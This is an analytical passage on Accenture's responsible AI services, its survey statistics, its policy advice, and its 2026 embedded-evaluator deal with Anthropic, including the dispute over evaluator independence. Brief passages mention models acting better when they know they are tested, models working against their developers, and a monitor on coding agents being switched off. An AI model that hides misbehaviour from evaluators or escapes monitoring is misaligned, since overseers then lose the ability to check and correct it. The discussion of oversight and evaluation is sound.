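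| Monitoring and compliance support | Watch pass rates and legal requirements after release | Alerts, reports and records to show a regulator |
| Enterprise impact | Consider recruiters' jobs, applicants' privacy and energy use | Advice for the departments concerned |

Accenture designed the platform for AI that runs on AWS, so clients would presumably need something else for models on other clouds. The announcement described what the platform would do but included no results from clients.

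Accenture's published client stories are anonymous. One concerns a consumer healthcare company that had no list of its high-risk AI and nobody clearly responsible for it. Accenture compared the company's practices with regulations, drafted principles and policies, proposed an operating model and helped to screen its AI applications for risk. Accenture says the company is now "confident in its AI usage" and plans to publish a paper on its position. The other client, an Asian manufacturer, halved the time its staff needed to complete an AI ethics checklist. Accenture didn't report whether staff caught more or fewer problems, so the time saved doesn't show that the checks improved.

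Speed is also the main result in Microsoft's *Accenture champions responsible AI, gains faster time to market*, a case study of a platform Accenture built on Microsoft's cloud. Accenture had deployed more than 75 uses of AI, 16 of them in production, and halved the time needed to build an application. Microsoft credits the platform with making AI safe and compliant but doesn't give a comparable figure for errors or harm.

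### Advice, assurance and the missing certificate

Most of this is advice rather than assurance. A rejected applicant or a regulator would want assurance from somebody who didn't help build the controls. Managed monitoring is awkward because, if Accenture also designed the client's controls, every serious fault it finds may reflect badly on its own earlier work.

Companies that certify others have rules for this. ERM CVS's *ISO 42001 Certification Artificial Intelligence Management System* says the company carries out internal audits only for organisations it doesn't certify. Accenture states in *From compliance to confidence* that it "does not provide legal, regulatory, audit or tax advice". This disclaimer is standard, but it means a client buying help with the EU AI Act still needs its own lawyers. The healthcare company used an outside firm to set up its monitoring of new laws.

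Accenture could get some independent assurance about its own programme by seeking certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* explains that an accredited certifier audits the organisation, and a separate accreditation body checks the certifier's competence and impartiality. Two of Accenture's rivals are already certified. Cognizant (2024) announced its certificate in December 2024 and said it was the first global IT services company to have one. BCG (2026) followed in January 2026.

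Accenture does not appear to hold the certificate. Its 2025 report lists ISO certificates for information security and privacy but not this one, and its entries in the public register of BSI, a British certifier, cover information security and cloud services. Another body could have issued one, but Accenture would probably advertise it, since it advertises its other certificates and says that keeping them requires regular reviews or audits. A certificate would mean that an outsider had looked at the register, the ratings and the records. It wouldn't prove that the CV tool was fair, because the standard covers the management system and not the results of each model.

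### Where the 2% figure comes from

Accenture's main argument for these services is that only 2% of companies have fully put responsible AI into practice. It cited its own research for this figure both when it appointed Chakraborty and when it announced the AWS platform. On its page about the compliance programme, Accenture adds that these companies had "self-identified", so the figure is based on companies' own judgement of their readiness.

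The 96% that Chakraborty compares with the 2% is less certain. He has described it as the share of executives who treat AI risk as a priority, but on the page about the programme it is the share of organisations that support some government regulation of AI. Two different questions may have produced the same percentage. If not, he is comparing support for regulation with readiness, and a company could easily support regulation without being ready.

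The 2% most likely comes from a survey that Accenture ran with Stanford University in early 2024, though it isn't among the survey's main published results. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) explain in *Responsible AI in the Global Context* that an outside firm recruited senior executives at 1,000 companies, each with yearly revenue of roughly $500 million or more. The executives answered up to 39 questions, and the researchers gave each company two scores out of 100.

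The organisational score covers matters such as governance, training and support from leaders. It is the average of eight answers, each worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. The operational score covers practical safeguards, such as bias correction and red-teaming:

operational score = 100 × (relevant safeguards fully in place) / (all relevant safeguards)

A company needed a score of at least 87.5 to reach the top level. Nine per cent did so on the organisational score and 0.8%, or about eight companies, on the operational score. None did so on both. Reuel and colleagues concluded that companies' plans were ahead of their practice, which could give outsiders a false sense of security.

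That is plausible, but the scoring exaggerates the gap. A half-finished policy earns some organisational points, while a half-finished safeguard earns no operational points. The operational score also counts only safeguards against risks that the executive chose as relevant. A company that recognises two risks and has all eight matching safeguards would score 100, while one that recognises eight risks and has 24 of 32 safeguards would score 75, despite having three times as many. The researchers found that companies naming more risks had lower operational scores and suggested that more risks make the work more complex, but the formula could explain part of that link.

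The answers are also uncertain because nobody checked them against the companies' systems, and executives have reason to flatter their employers. In an earlier survey by BCG (2021), 55% of respondents overestimated how advanced their responsible AI programmes were. Reuel and colleagues also excluded executives who had no view of their company's decisions on responsible AI, and chose companies that had identified AI risks or expected regulation. Both choices probably made the sample look better prepared than large companies in general. The true share of fully prepared companies is therefore likely to be very small, even if 2% is wrong.

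Accenture's interest in selling responsible AI services shows in how it used the survey results. *From compliance to confidence*, which Chakraborty co-wrote, says that most companies seem to underestimate their risks, and cites as evidence that executives selected an average of 4.4 risks from a list of 13. Some of those companies may face fewer risks. The report also says that becoming a "pioneer", its top level, would raise a company's revenue from AI by 18%. That figure is the average of the executives' guesses, and no company had reached that level on Accenture's overall score. Accenture used itself as the example of the level just below, which 14% of the surveyed companies had reached.

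The Stanford researchers' involvement makes the survey easier to criticise, which is valuable, but it doesn't make the executives' answers more accurate. Three of the seven authors work at Stanford, and the paper explains the scoring and warns that executives may have given answers that made them look good. A version by Reuel and colleagues appeared in 2025 at FAccT, an academic conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

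Later research, also done with partners close to the business, has reached similar conclusions. Accenture's *Thrive with responsible AI* (2024) reports that no company was fully mature, based on a survey of more than 1,000 executives that AWS, which supplies the platform, helped to run. The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation*, a guide written with Accenture, reports that less than 1% of organisations have comprehensive, forward-looking responsible AI, though it uses a stricter definition than the one behind the 2%.

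## Evaluating AI developers and advising governments

Accenture advises governments on AI rules and sells companies help in following them. It therefore knows a lot about how the rules work in practice and has a commercial interest in what they require. In September 2026 it also became an evaluator inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

### What Accenture told NIST in 2019

In 2019, NIST asked companies for advice on the federal plan for AI standards it was preparing. In its submission, to which it attached the technical paper on its fairness tool, Accenture recommended "flexible guiding principles" that would combine restrictive rules with open-ended ones, so that the principles could keep up with the technology and still be specific enough to apply.

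It also argued that there is no one definition of fairness and that officials would struggle to endorse one, citing 21 definitions compiled by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton. Chouldechova's theorem on conflicting fairness measures supports this view. But if the law doesn't specify a measure, the company under scrutiny will choose it. A regulator could avoid this by making companies publish several measures and defend the one they act on. Accenture suggested a more limited form of disclosure, in which organisations would explain why they chose a data set, why the inferences they draw from it are relevant, and whether the data suit the people the system will serve. It pointed out that data about Iowans would not be suitable for a system serving New York.

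Accenture demanded more for people harmed by a system. It said transparency was necessary but insufficient, and that in areas such as criminal justice, health care and finance, people also need "agency", meaning the ability to take meaningful action against harm. A borrower refused a loan, for example, would need an explanation and a way to challenge the refusal, which the fairness tool did not offer.

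Accenture advised against an ethics committee that reviews a product at the end of development. It preferred one that educates staff early and finds outside experts to help shape the design. But a committee that only educates can't stop a bad product. Several groups at Rakova and colleagues' workshop favoured a veto, which could stop one. Accenture also saw a long-term benefit in protecting employees who raise concerns.

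The submission's advice on security still applies. Accenture explained that nobody can test every possible input to a model, and that the usual tests use random inputs, while attackers choose inputs designed to make the model fail. It recommended limiting how fast anyone can send inputs, checking those inputs, and building models that are harder to fool. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, is based on the same reasoning.

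Accenture also used the submission to describe its own AI platform, citing its nearly 250 applications and the 1,500 AI patents behind it. This description reads like marketing, though it was partly relevant because NIST had asked about the state of the market.

### The Senate forum, the NIST consortium and later advice

Chakraborty spoke at the US Senate's AI Insight Forum on 1 November 2023. Leaders Magazine puts his appearance in 2024, but Accenture (2023) dated its written statement 1 November, and Axios (2023) had listed him as a speaker the day before the forum. HRPA, an association of human resources executives, called him Accenture's global responsible AI lead in its account of the meeting, so he held that title at least six months before Accenture made him Chief Responsible AI Officer.

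When Accenture announced that promotion, it described Chakraborty as "a member" of the forum, which was a series of meetings that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held with invited guests, not a standing body. Chakraborty spoke at the third meeting, which was about AI's effect on work in industries such as medicine, manufacturing and hospitality. A day earlier, Accenture had sent a managing director who specialised in changes to the workforce to testify before a Senate subcommittee on employment (Morley Ryan, 2023, *Testimony of Mary Kate Morley Ryan*). Accenture had about 733,000 employees at the time, and clients were paying it to change how their staff worked, so it had relevant experience and an obvious stake in the subject.

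Schumer told reporters that the problem could not be solved without legislation. In May 2024, the senators who ran the forum published a policy roadmap, not a bill. It would be hard to trace any rule to what Accenture told them.

Accenture also joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC), which NIST set up to help develop AI testing and guidance. The Commerce Department named more than 200 members in February 2024, including AI developers, universities and civil society groups. Each had to sign a cooperative research agreement with NIST and contribute something useful, such as expertise, data or models. With so many members, membership alone is weak evidence of how much work a company did. In June 2025 the department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a greater focus on American competitiveness and national security.

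Chakraborty has continued to discuss regulation in public, calling the regulatory space "complex" in Accenture's *Rethinking Responsible AI*, a conversation with Cathy Li of the World Economic Forum. Many of Accenture's clients would agree, and some pay the company for help with regulation. Flexible principles like those it recommended in 2019 need more interpretation than fixed rules do, and consultants sell help with that interpretation. Officials have good reason to ask Accenture whether a proposed rule would work inside a large company, but they should be more careful with its views on how much room for judgement the rule should leave.

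### The agreement with Anthropic

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate its models from the inside. Accenture's evaluators are to do three kinds of testing:

- red-teaming and other evaluations of models
- alignment assessments, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend
- tests of safeguards, the measures meant to stop people from misusing a model

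Anthropic described embedded evaluators as outsiders with access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. They can also check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments, and report incidents. Anthropic said that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

Faculty, a London AI company that Accenture agreed to buy in January 2026, leads the work. Accenture therefore acquired much of its expertise in this area only months before the agreement for this work. It is unclear whether Chakraborty's office has any part in the evaluations. His responsibilities would make some involvement natural, but a separate chain of command would be better for independence.

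Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026), a Reuters report, described the companies as "committing" the money, whereas Anthropic wrote only that they "expect to invest" it. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading, which suggests investors thought the agreement would be good for business. The investment is small for Accenture. Spread evenly, $1 billion is $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of the company's revenue at its latest quarterly rate.

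Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should be able to see or how they should report their findings, and that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators.

### What evaluators can learn from the inside

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A developer's staff may use a powerful model for months before the public can, and a model that works against its developer could do harm in that time. Many risks also depend on the procedures around a model, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to do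 embedded work itself, but the reasons are sound.

Suppose a developer promises to monitor everything its coding agents do internally. An outsider who has only the finished model can't check this, but an embedded evaluator can get a list of the systems the agents run on, compare it with the monitoring records, and ask engineers about any system that is missing. The evaluator might learn that one team switched the monitor off because it slowed their work.

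Access also affects how many tests an evaluator can run. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing it happen at least once in n independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 10,000 runs, an evaluator has a 9.5% chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests and a 95% chance in 30,000. A company whose staff use the model millions of times a day would encounter the failure hundreds of times a day. An evaluator who can read the company's usage records may find it without running new tests.

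Accenture may be particularly useful for testing AI agents. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, has pointed out that an agent's abilities depend on the software around the model as well as on the model. Mercer (2026), in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, reported her remark that better software could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. Accenture builds such software for banks, hospitals and governments, so it should know how companies connect Claude to their systems and what goes wrong when they do. Anthropic gave this knowledge as a reason for choosing Accenture. The knowledge is less obviously useful for judging whether an unreleased model is deceiving its developers, and Accenture will depend heavily on Faculty for that work.

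### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Accenture had been a major Anthropic partner for nine months when the two announced the evaluation work. In December 2025 Anthropic said the companies were forming a joint business group to sell Claude to large organisations. About 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, and tens of thousands of its developers would use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called this the tool's largest deployment yet. The companies also planned joint products for regulated industries such as banking and health care, and agreed to invest together in a centre for designing new products.

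A serious safety finding could therefore cost Accenture money even if Anthropic took it well. If Faculty's evaluators reported that a new Claude model sometimes deceived its users, Accenture's sales staff would have to explain this to the banks and hospitals they were trying to sell it to. Accenture would also have to consider its own developers' use of Claude.

Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) noted that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days earlier, so it does not rely on Anthropic alone. Having two such partners makes it easier for Accenture to risk offending one. It also means Accenture has people inside Anthropic while helping to sell the products of Anthropic's closest competitor, so it needs strict barriers between its evaluators and everyone else.

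### The dispute over independence

On the same day as Anthropic's announcement, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They called on all companies building the most advanced AI models to embed outside evaluators. One of their conditions was that evaluators should have no "other significant commercial business" with the companies they assess. They did not name Accenture, but it is hard to see how the company could meet that condition.

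Rumman Chowdhury signed the letter in a personal capacity, as did Narayanan, whose work Accenture had cited to NIST. Chowdhury's signature shows that she supports a standard her former employer appears not to meet, but not necessarily that she objects to this agreement.

The table compares Accenture's position with that of METR, a nonprofit evaluator that also works inside Anthropic.

| The letter's condition | Accenture | METR |
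|---|---|---|
| Independence from the developer | Large customer and sales partner, with Anthropic funding the work | Evaluated one recent model under an unpaid agreement |
| Several evaluators with different views | One of at least three working with Anthropic | Has disagreed with Anthropic in public |
| Open methods and findings | No agreed reporting standard at the announcement | Publishes results and discloses redactions |
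| Protection from retaliation | Unclear, and Anthropic could cut both fees and other business | Has less money at stake, but could lose access |
| Access like that of senior staff | Comparable to an employee's | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors |

Anthropic has conceded part of the criticism. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company said that the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, and that it was paying directly because neither source existed yet. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint about fees, but it doesn't address the sales partnership, because Accenture would still earn money by selling Claude even if a government paid for all of Faculty's work.

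In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. This test is easier to pass than the letter's condition. Accenture might well count as financially independent, because it is large enough to lose all its Anthropic business and survive comfortably. But a company can want to keep a customer or supplier happy without depending on it. Accenture's operational independence is also doubtful, because tens of thousands of its developers use Anthropic's tool.

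Anthropic has compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. But the evaluators here lack the independence of a bank examiner, who works for a public authority and doesn't sell the bank's products.

Nonprofit evaluators also have ties to funders, AI developers and one another. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, for such ties. He argued that many of its members grew with money from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk, and that the same people keep appearing on their boards and staff. The head of one member organisation had previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics.

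This is a fair challenge to anyone who assumes that nonprofits are independent. People who share friends, donors and beliefs with a developer's staff may go easy on that developer, or may exaggerate the dangers that their donors care about. But the challenge does little to defend Accenture, which may make its own product harder to sell if it finds a serious fault. A safety nonprofit that finds one has done what its donors pay for. The best protection is probably to use several evaluators with different interests, as the letter also recommended. Anthropic has moved in this direction by working with METR and SecureBio, another evaluator, and has held early talks with Hugging Face.

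### How other evaluators have reported

METR's work gives some idea of what useful reports from Accenture would look like. Six of its employees work in Anthropic's offices, according to Mercer. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove sensitive information in categories agreed beforehand, and it decides what falls into them.

In November 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from models as of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This is fairly good evidence that an evaluator with deep access to a company can still contradict it publicly.

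METR's other reports show the limits of the arrangement. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate concern. METR could share its main conclusions on risk and say where they relied on redacted material. METR (2026) also drafted a summary of its tests on the model Claude Mythos 5.2, let Anthropic review and edit it, and approved the final text.

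When a developer removes most of the evidence, readers have to rely on the evaluator, so the evaluator's independence matters more. If a reassuring conclusion rests on hidden evidence, readers would have less reason to trust it from Accenture than from METR, even if Faculty's engineers had done equally careful work.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with different partners, the specialist organisations METR, Apollo, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choices but argued that the access fell short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, so Accenture isn't the only evaluator whose independence is in question.

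Apollo's terms are more detailed than anything Accenture appears to have published about its own. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and write two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This rule limits the value of talking to staff, since OpenAI may not confirm the most useful things they say, but at least readers know about it.

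Accenture had begun working with Anthropic as an evaluator by mid-October, but does not appear to have published any findings by early December. That is understandable after less than three months, particularly for a team still building capacity. Anthropic aims to produce a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence.
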